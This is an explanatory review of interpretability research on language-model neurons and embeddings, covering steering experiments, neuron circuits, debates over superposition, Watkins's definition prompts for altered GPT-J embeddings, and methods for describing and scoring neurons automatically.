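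The developers started each push with a vector 1.25 times as long as the stream vector and shortened it only if the reply was incoherent, to no less than half the stream vector's length. Adding a perpendicular vector of these lengths turns the stream by 27 to 51 degrees, which erases much of what the model has computed about the prompt. Tests with random vectors of the same length would show how many of the personas depend on the neuron rather than on the size of the push. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the developers merely grouped the prompts differently for processing, although 536 of 580 clear personas survived such reruns. The library is most useful as a list of candidates to test with smaller pushes and on other prompts.

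### The older case against neurons

In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

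Results were similar in image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. Superposition seemed to explain why neurons did worse, and many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders.

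### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no activation function to fix their axes and so resemble residual stream coordinates more than neurons.

To test this, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small sets of internal units that suffice for a particular behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and paired each with a version that calls for the other verb form, in this case "The parent". They scored each neuron by

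(h − h′)·∂m/∂h

where h and h′ are its activations on the two versions, m is the gap between the logits of the two verbs, and the derivative estimates how much the gap responds to the neuron. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the gap remained. They also did the reverse and averaged out only the circuit, which should destroy the gap.

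Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With a better method for estimating the derivative, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, making neurons as compact a basis as autoencoder features.

Even a compact circuit could consist of neurons that nobody can describe, so Arora and colleagues studied how the chat version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons for that question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor they chose between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label for every group except "state", which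 left the top answer unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Because the researchers chose these 23 neurons for their descriptions, the result is only weak evidence about the other 234.

They then tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by multiplying the neuron's activation by a factor from 0 to 2. This is some of the best evidence that a single neuron can have one recognizable function. The edits were modest compared with those in the persona experiment, and the neuron behaved consistently across many prompts, but a search had selected it for its influence on this exact task.

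### Did the network pack unrelated things together?

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, re-examined the older evidence and concluded that most of the field, Cammarata included, had misread it. According to the superposition account, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated things into the same neuron because they don't interfere with each other there. Cammarata proposes that most neurons with several uses got them through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might well call its uses unrelated.

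The disagreement affects how researchers can study neurons. If a neuron's uses are combined arbitrarily, knowing one doesn't help predict the others, and researchers need a second network to separate them. If the uses grew out of one another, each should have a traceable link to the rest, and researchers can study the neuron without a second network.

Cammarata's most complete evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model behind some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the small versions, neurons covered coarser concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. This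 finding is the strongest part of the evidence against superposition, which predicts more arbitrary mixtures of concepts when neurons are scarce.

The evidence for language models is less settled. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the automated tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

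An ingenious judge could find a connection between almost any two topics after the fact. To measure this, researchers could give the judge a random mix of texts that activate different neurons and count how often the judge calls them related. Following a neuron through training avoids much of the problem because it shows whether each new use appeared next to an old one.

Superposition might also exist in one part of a model and be absent from another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream of models near their full capacity, but not in their neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B has far more neurons than its residual stream has coordinates (4,096). At most 4,096 of the neurons' output vectors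 can be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap even if each neuron has a clear function. If Linsefors is right, we should expect readable neurons and unreadable stream coordinates in the same model.

### How much of a neuron's activity matters

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts the router had chosen. This increased the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. For example, a loss of 2 nats per token would rise to 2.06, and the model would on average give the correct next token about 6 percent less probability.

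Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description of a neuron can therefore be useful even if it doesn't cover the weak activations, where much of the apparent polysemanticity lies. For the same reason, an edit that stays within a neuron's usual weak range may have no visible effect, even if the neuron has a clear function.

Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drove it in a given text and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar traces into "modes". Two texts about different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado", perhaps because the two words end in the same letters.

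Every direction in activation space, even a random mixture of neurons, has some texts that activate it most strongly. A low number of modes therefore means little without a comparison. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in this part of their work. Neurons are special in this respect only if random mixtures are harder to describe with a few functions.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. A judge model given a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because the description "US states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text nearly as well as "Colorado" would.

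In the second, harder test, the judge used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values with the predicted ones. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100 percent is the most such a repair could achieve. In the third test, a model could use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. All three tests concern when a neuron fires, so they don't show what the model will write if someone increases the neuron's activation.

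### A neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would look polysemantic from a list of such prompts alone, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

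The neuron's gate opens only when its up-projection is negative. Its strong activations are therefore all negative, as in the second row of the table above, and "John" lies along −w. Making the activation more negative promotes "John". Raising it by 10 would push the model away from "John" and toward whatever +w promotes, which the neuron never does when its gate is open. An experimenter unaware of the gate could easily change the activation in the wrong direction and give the neuron a label unrelated to its normal function.

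Researchers disagree about whether to call such a neuron monosemantic, partly because they use different tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and notes that a unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to play a single causal role, but its inputs don't seem coherent when judged by the topics of its prompts. The causal role is more important for predicting how an edit will change the text.

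Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, or Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a result changes when each number in the starting vector changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to estimate which concepts a vector in a middle layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and they get more reliable readings by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the poor ones.

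With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two meanings, but their test would not detect this because the neuron never adds both concepts at once.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier work had suggested that models represent a concept differently in different layers, which would make neurons in those layers hard to compare. If the result holds up, researchers can compare neurons from different layers by their output vectors alone.

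Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change a large number of neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Seeing no change after switching off one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is unrelated to the answer. When Arora and colleagues changed a "capital" neuron, the model named the state instead of the capital. This result is consistent with facts being spread over many neurons, because the model may still have known the capital.

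*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods.

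The steering result is the more striking of the two, because nobody had trained these vectors to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. But they were selected from hundreds of thousands of output vectors, so a good match for a given behaviour can exist even if most neurons would be useless for steering.

### Larger models and other kinds of text

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allows each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measures how many neurons the model has to keep on each token.

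The share of neurons a model needs on each token fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without a mixture of experts). In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
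|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from how the test is defined. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is fewer nats, and the test becomes stricter as models grow. Even so, nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one token. The figure is compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because preserving the whole prediction takes far more neurons than separating two forms of a verb. Their test measured only that separation and left the other neurons at their average values.

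None of this refutes Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, since a model could use many neurons at once and each could still have a clear meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

The 92.2 percent figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to stay within the same loss.

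The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond only to code because they receive little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

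Another objection, from testingthewaters, is that the legibility of neurons depends on the text researchers use. testingthewaters wants to see the Goodfire results repeated on randomly generated patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on jailbreaks and on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A "Colorado" neuron that fires in an article about Denver hardly meets this standard, because the prompt already reveals the topic. Unusual texts are especially relevant to editing experiments, because a strong edit can put the model into states that ordinary documents rarely produce, and a description based on ordinary documents may not apply to those states.

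## Asking the model to define altered embeddings

An experimenter can alter a token embedding, put it in a word's place, and ask the model to define it, because the model treats any vector there as a word. This is more direct than changing a neuron or a stream coordinate, where a person or a second model has to work out from the altered text what the change meant.

Matthew Watkins, who posts on the forum LessWrong as mwatkins, wrote a series of posts from December 2023 to April 2024 in which he asked a language model to define altered embeddings. Most of his vectors did not correspond to any word, so nobody could look up the right definition.

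### Building a word that does not exist

The series begins with *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), which studies GPT-J, an older open-weight model. GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and each token's embedding has 4,096 coordinates.

Watkins came across the effect while working on spelling. Earlier work had found directions in GPT-J's embedding space that indicate a word's first letter, and he was subtracting the direction for H from the embedding of "hatred". After a small subtraction, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike. As he subtracted more, the definition became circular and then changed to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Subtracting random directions changed the definitions of other words in the same way, so the effect did not depend on spelling.

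He then left real words behind and sampled the space directly:

1. Average all the token embeddings to get their centre, the centroid c.
2. Pick a distance r and a random direction u of length 1, and compute x = c + r·u.
3. Store x in the embedding matrix as if it were a token's row.
4. Give the model the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", with the new entry between the quotation marks, and record what it writes.

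Watkins sampled 100 such points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, up to 10,000. Nearly all real tokens lie at a distance of about 1.

A random direction changes all 4,096 coordinates at once, typically by r/64 each, so these experiments do not test single coordinates. Testing coordinate i alone would mean replacing u with eᵢ, the unit vector along that coordinate. Trying both signs and four distances for every coordinate would take 32,768 definitions, about three times as many as Watkins collected from GPT-J. A coordinate would deserve a label only if its definitions shared a theme that was absent from the definitions he collected along random directions at the same distance.

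### What GPT-J wrote

The definitions changed with distance from the centroid, and a few odd themes kept coming back.

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group |
| About 1, where real tokens lie | Group members, people in authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | Animals appear first, then plants; also royalty, religious groups and holes |
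| 2 to 200 | Small things, often round, flat, sharp or yellowish-white; pieces of metal, cloth, stone or wood |
| Above 500 | Members of a group with something in common |

Watkins called this a crude and rather bizarre ontology, arranged in layers around the centroid, and said he had no explanation for it. The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where real words lie. Jan Kulveit speculated in the comments that vectors there might resemble those the model uses for concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander".

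Later, Watkins took 1,000 random points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1, where over 95 percent of real tokens are. Of the model's definitions, 62.9 percent were about group membership, 13.4 percent about being able to do something, 10.5 percent about making something and 6.9 percent about states of being. The model defined none of the points as anything specific, like "broccoli" or "transistor", so embeddings that it can define specifically must fill a tiny part of this region.

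Near the centroid, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90 percent of the answers at distance 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'", and answers about people and groups no longer appeared. When Watkins named the *Oxford English Dictionary* in the prompt, 95 percent were "'to be' or 'to have'". The vectors all came from the same small neighbourhood, so these definitions seem to depend more on the sentence around the vector than on the vector itself. "A typical definition of" suggests a noun, while "means" also allows a verb. Farther from the centroid, the three prompts gave much more similar results.

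### How far a word's meaning reaches

The results differ for vectors near real words, because those words have meanings to define. In *Mapping the semantic void II* (February 2024), Watkins drew a line from the centroid through the embedding of each of ten words and prompted GPT-J to define points along it. The embedding for "broccoli" is about 1 from the centroid, and the definitions described some kind of vegetable at every point tested from 0.53 to 145. Just below 0.53, the definition was "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". For most of the other words, the definitions also stopped matching the word at roughly half its normal distance from the centroid.

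Watkins also moved from one word's embedding to another's in ten steps. Between "radio" and "laundry", the model defined the embedding as a broadcast medium or station for the first five steps, then as a place where people buy or sell things, then as a place where clothes are washed. The definition usually switched about halfway. He had hoped for surreal blends of the two words but found few.

In a further experiment, he moved word embeddings in random directions. When he rescaled each result to the word's original distance from the centroid, almost no trace of the definition remained once the vector was more than 1 away from the word. Without rescaling, traces remained even at a distance of 4.6.

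A word's embedding can be written as c + d, where c is the centroid, or average embedding, and d is the word's difference from it. In all of these results, the model's definition seems to depend on how much of d remains, and much less on how far the vector has moved. On the line from the centroid, the definition fails when less than about half of d is left. Halfway between two words, the vector contains half of each word's d. On a sphere of radius 1, a point at distance 1 from the word has turned by 60 degrees, and since cos 60° = 0.5, it again keeps half of d. A random push without rescaling leaves d nearly intact, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to d, and the meaning survives over a much greater distance.

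That would make single-coordinate edits hard to interpret with this method. Adding α to coordinate 300 of "broccoli" barely changes d, so GPT-J should go on describing a vegetable until α is very large. If the embeddings varied equally in all directions, each coordinate would have a standard deviation of about 1/64, and a push of 4.6 would be nearly 300 standard deviations. We could learn little about the coordinate from an unchanged definition, and a changed one might only mean that the push had overwhelmed the rest of the embedding.

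The account is based on ten words in one model. Watkins also used a temperature of zero, at which a definition can change between distances of 0.5256 and 0.5258 even though the underlying probabilities have hardly changed.

### Other models, and no vector at all

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, from April 2024, extends the experiment to another fifteen open base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. They range in size from Pythia 70M to Pythia 12B and include Mistral 7B and versions of GPT-2, OpenLLaMA and StableLM. Watkins sampled 50 points at each distance, and group membership was again by far the most common theme.

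Some definitions matched word for word across models. Nine of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, wrote "a person who is not a member of the clergy" for at least one vector. Ten described someone outside the Church of England, and eight someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, in the same words each time. Holes, small round objects and pieces of wood or metal also appeared across the model families. But at large distances, five of the models wrote garbage where others wrote about groups.

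Several of the sixteen models learned from overlapping web text, and all of them saw the same English dictionary style. They could therefore write similar definitions even if their embedding spaces are organized differently, so their results are not sixteen independent pieces of evidence.

Watkins got the most informative result without an altered embedding, by asking for a definition with nothing between the quotation marks. GPT-J defined the empty string as a person who belongs to a group with a common characteristic. Pythia 2.8B and 12B gave the non-Mormon definition. A colleague with access to the base version of GPT-4 got "a person who is not a member of the clergy" from many different wordings of the prompt. At a slightly higher temperature, the same model also wrote about small round pieces of metal.

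Watkins had expected definitions of emptiness or silence. He compared the model to someone guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear, which seems apt. If the themes appear with no vector present, finding them with a random vector is poor evidence that the vector means anything.

### The thin-shell calculation

The first post describes GPT-J's tokens as lying where two hollow shells intersect, one of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the centroid. Readers objected that any large cloud of random points in so many dimensions would look like this.

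Suppose each of n coordinates varies around its average following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The squared distance from the centroid is a sum of n squares, and the random variation in such a sum largely cancels out. For large n,

distance ≈ σ√n, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2

so the relative thickness of the shell is 1/√(2n). For 4,096 coordinates this is 1.1 percent. Almost every point lies at nearly the same distance from the centre, although nothing has put it there on purpose.

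The second shell follows from the first. GPT-J's centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and a typical token is about 1 from the centroid, in a direction almost perpendicular to the line between the centroid and the origin. By Pythagoras, the token's distance from the origin is √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99, which matches the observed 2. In the comments on the first post, the user leogao demonstrated this with 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, and Carl Feynman added that the points lie in infinitely many shells, one around any reference point.

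Watkins conceded that the shells were a general feature of such clouds, unrelated to GPT-J's training, and added a correction to the post.

However, the figures in the April post imply that the real shells are considerably thicker than the calculation predicts.

| Model | Coordinates | Mean distance from centroid | Thickness, observed | Thickness, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3.39 | 11.3% | 2.6% |
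| GPT-J | 4,096 | 1.00 | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.17 | 11.2% | 1.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 5,120 | 1.29 | 4.7% | 1.0% |

Outliers explain part of the gap in GPT-J, where some tokens lie as close as 0.06 to the centroid. Many of these are "glitch tokens", strings so rare in the training text that their embeddings hardly moved from their random starting points. But even the middle 95 percent of tokens spread over about 0.9 to 1.1, while a round cloud would put them between 0.98 and 1.02. Tokens must vary more in some directions than in others, or some kinds of token must lie farther out than others.

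Dmitry Vaintrob, who made the same geometric point in the comments, was more surprised by the position of the centroid. If 50,257 vectors of length 2 pointed in random directions, their average would have a length of about 0.009. The centroid's actual length is 1.718, so all the tokens share a large common component. This property of GPT-J explains why sampling around the centroid gave orderly results while sampling around the origin did not.

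### Does normalization produce the layers?

Joseph Miller objected in the comments that GPT-J normalizes every vector before using it, so distances in the raw space may mean little. Watkins at first found this a plausible explanation for the vague definitions at extreme distances. He changed his mind after the empty-string result, because that prompt contains only ordinary tokens.

The result shows that the themes can arise without an unusual vector, but some arithmetic suggests that normalization still affects how they change with distance. The first layer receives only the direction of x from the origin. The angle between x and the centroid is arctan(r/1.718), which gives 3 degrees at r = 0.1, 30 degrees at r = 1 and 80 degrees at r = 10. Moving away from the centroid therefore changes the first layer's input a lot at first and much less later. The direction turns by only 15 degrees between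 distances of 6 and 94, which explains why the "broccoli" definition was so stable.

The angle hardly changes between r = 100 (89 degrees) and r = 1,000 (89.9 degrees), yet the definitions go from varied to generic. This is probably because each layer adds its output to the stream, and these additions are too small to turn a vector of length 1,000 much. An ordinary embedding has a length of about 2, so the layers can turn it into something quite different. With the longer vector, every later layer receives almost the raw embedding, which it was not trained to process. One could test this by shrinking the distant vectors to length 2 while keeping their directions. If this explanation is right, points from r = 100 and r = 1,000 should then give the same kinds of definition.

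### Stock phrases and empty templates

A commenter on the April post blamed the low temperature for the definition "a person who is not a member of the Church of England". Each word is likely to follow the words before it, even if the whole phrase is rare. Suppose the most likely continuation has a probability of 40 percent at each of four points in a definition. At temperature 0 the model always picks that continuation, but at temperature 1 it would produce the same definition in only 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, of samples.

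One of Watkins's results supports this. He gave the GPT-4 base model the start of a definition, ending in "not a member of the Church", and sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Over 30 percent of the continuations named the Latter-day Saints, and nearly all the rest named England. Few churches have names that begin with "the Church", so once the model has written those words, it almost automatically gives a very specific answer. The commenter predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a more representative set of definitions.

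Low temperature does not explain why the model begins with a person and a group, or why it contradicts itself. Thirteen of the models produced definitions of the form "a thing that is not a thing" or "a person who is not a person". Another commenter suggested that the contradiction could arise when the model starts with a common template, "an X that is not Y", and its attention blocks get no information from the word being defined to fill in Y. The model would then fall back on more basic patterns, such as repeating a recent word, and the nearest word that fits the grammar is X. Watkins had speculated similarly that models treat some of these vectors like an empty string.

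This suggestion can be tested. If it is right, blocking the model from attending to the first "person" when it fills in Y should make it write something sensible, such as "a person who is not a librarian". If it still wrote "a person who is not a person", the contradiction would have to come from the vector. The model's answer should also become fixed in a later layer when the prompt contains a real word than when it contains an invented one.

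### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The stock-phrase and template explanations are compatible, and both are probably partly true. But neither fully explains the region from 5 to 10, where different vectors produced very different definitions even at temperature zero. The vectors influenced the text there, but this may have been because they had a meaning in the model or because an arbitrary change made one stock phrase more likely than another.

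To tell these apart, one could take 100 random vectors at the same distance and get 20 definitions of each at temperature 1, using two very differently worded prompts. A judge would then try to match each vector's definitions from one prompt with its definitions from the other. If the vectors have meanings, the judge should do much better than the 1 percent expected by chance. If they only bias the model toward some answers over others, the effect should depend on the wording and the matching should fail. Running the same test on real words would show how well the judge can do at best.

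Two additional controls would address the other explanations. Sampling definitions of the empty string in the same way would show what the model writes without a vector. Blocking all attention to the vector's position would show whether the model uses the vector, since a definition that stays the same doesn't depend on it. Researchers could run the same test on a single coordinate.

### Later work on definition prompts

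In August 2024, *Self-explaining SAE features* cited Watkins's method as a forerunner and applied it to the directions a sparse autoencoder learns. The method prompts the model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaces the stream vector at "X" in an early layer with the direction multiplied by some factor. The answers depended heavily on this factor. If it was too small, the model gave contradictory answers, and if it was too large, it gave answers generic enough to fit almost any word. Watkins saw a similar drift toward generic definitions far from the centroid, but the autoencoder's directions had other descriptions to compare the answers with.

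A model generated those descriptions from texts that activated each direction, and the two methods agreed about half the time. In a manual check of 100 disagreements, under the stricter of two standards, only the definition prompt was right in 20 cases and only the text-based label was right in 21. The definition prompt tended to miss spelling patterns. For a direction that responds to words starting with "Char", it produced definitions of charity and of something charming, which didn't reveal the pattern. Asking the model to repeat "X" worked better there.

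Vectors from inside a network also differ statistically from input embeddings, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as the reason that untrained readouts are unreliable. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, addressed this by training a small adapter while leaving Llama 3.1 8B unchanged. In its simplest useful form, it turns a vector h into

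f(h) = αh + b

where α is one number and b is a vector, both learned from examples with known labels. On vectors for Wikipedia topics, the untrained method put the right topic first in 1.3 percent of cases, this adapter in 79.4 percent and a more flexible one in 93.7 percent.

When Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on autoencoder directions instead, b alone accounted for about 85 percent of the improvement in predicting the labels. Since b is the same for every input, it cannot identify a particular concept. It may shift vectors toward those the model normally receives for words, or make the model's output follow the usual phrasing of labels. A simple adapter trained on those directions ranked the right Wikipedia topic first at most 8.7 percent of the time. Stored coordinates are yet another kind of vector, so an adapter trained on labelled directions might well lead to wrong descriptions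 of them.

Models seem able to report little about random directions, even large ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could identify where in a prompt researchers had injected a known concept. When random directions of the same length replaced the concept, accuracy was 0.84 percent for a Qwen model, 6.71 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for a Gemma model. However, a vector that belongs to no word can still acquire a meaning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) adds a new word to a frozen model and trains only its embedding until the word conveys a chosen concept. Finding such a vector takes training, which fits how rarely Watkins's random sampling hit anything specific.

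Other researchers train a separate model to describe vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models trained to answer free-form questions about vectors inserted at placeholder tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilding step seems to offer a check that Watkins lacked, since a description with no information about the vector should be useless for rebuilding it.

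The check is weaker than it looks. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one such pair whose training began with deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3 percent of that pair's statements about the text were implausible, yet it accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the vectors, compared with 70 percent for a normally trained pair. Both describers usually got the last token right, which may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. Even for the normally trained describer, only 7.6 percent of statements were plausible. A describer can also fill gaps from its general knowledge, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), much as the GPT-4 base model did when it responded to an empty pair of quotation marks by referring to the clergy.

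## Turning samples into descriptions and scoring them

Any person or language model that reads a few samples from an altered model will find some theme in them. To support a claim such as "this dimension stands for weddings", an experimenter therefore has to test the description as well as write it. Experimenters usually write the description from some of the texts and test it on others.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use a test of this kind for neurons and autoencoder features. They raise one feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two randomly chosen features. They set the strengths so that all three change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. A judge model then reads the three sets of texts and picks the one that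 fits the description. If the description is useless, the judge can only guess and will be right a third of the time.

### What makes a dimension fire and what it does

Saying that a dimension "stands for weddings" can be an input-side description (texts about weddings activate it) or an output-side description (raising it makes the model write about weddings), and either can be true without the other.

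Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they increase its activation, the model writes about war. Someone who had read only the activating texts would expect the altered model to write business news. The altered samples alone would suggest a feature that fires on reports of battles. Together, the texts and samples suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

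A mismatch between the text that activates a feature and the text the feature makes the model produce is natural in a next-token predictor, because detecting one word helps predict a different one. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* describes a feature that activates strongly on "primary". Greatly increasing its activation makes the model repeat "school".

The strength of the change also affects the output. In an example from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the unaltered model continues "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" set to a strength of 1, the model continues with soccer and never mentions tennis. At a strength of 2, it writes about tennis and famous players.

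Output-side descriptions also take less computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues multiply a feature's vector by the unembedding matrix and ask a model to summarize the 50 tokens the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. Alternatively, they raise the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and summarize the tokens whose logits change most. Collecting activating texts means running the model on a large corpus, and a rare feature may not fire anywhere in it.

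For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set of samples 49 percent of the time with input-side descriptions and 56 percent with descriptions based on the unembedding. It did better still with descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence. For features and neurons in MLP layers, the judge was right only 45 to 50 percent of the time even with the best descriptions, so the descriptions often failed to show what a change had done.

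Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different but complementary aspects, for another 23 the output-side description was a more general version of the other, and for 13 they had no clear relation.

### The 2023 method

Most automated description follows a procedure from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the steps in notes for a university course:

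1. Run the small model on 50,000 excerpts of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these excerpts and their activations to GPT-4, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the description and some other text to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

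Simulation scoring measures how closely predicted activations track the actual ones. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

The procedure produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reports that the vast majority scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI adds that the descriptions leave out what a neuron does. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing the model to capitalize the next word or counting sentences.

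Bills and colleagues had a more demanding score as well. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed:

score = 1 − D(predicted)/D(average)

Here D is the average shift in the next-token probabilities, and "average" means holding the neuron at its mean activation. This score gives more weight to activations that matter to the output, but it concerns only when the neuron fires. The same is true of the similar test by Tigges and colleagues. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation because the test took a lot of compute.

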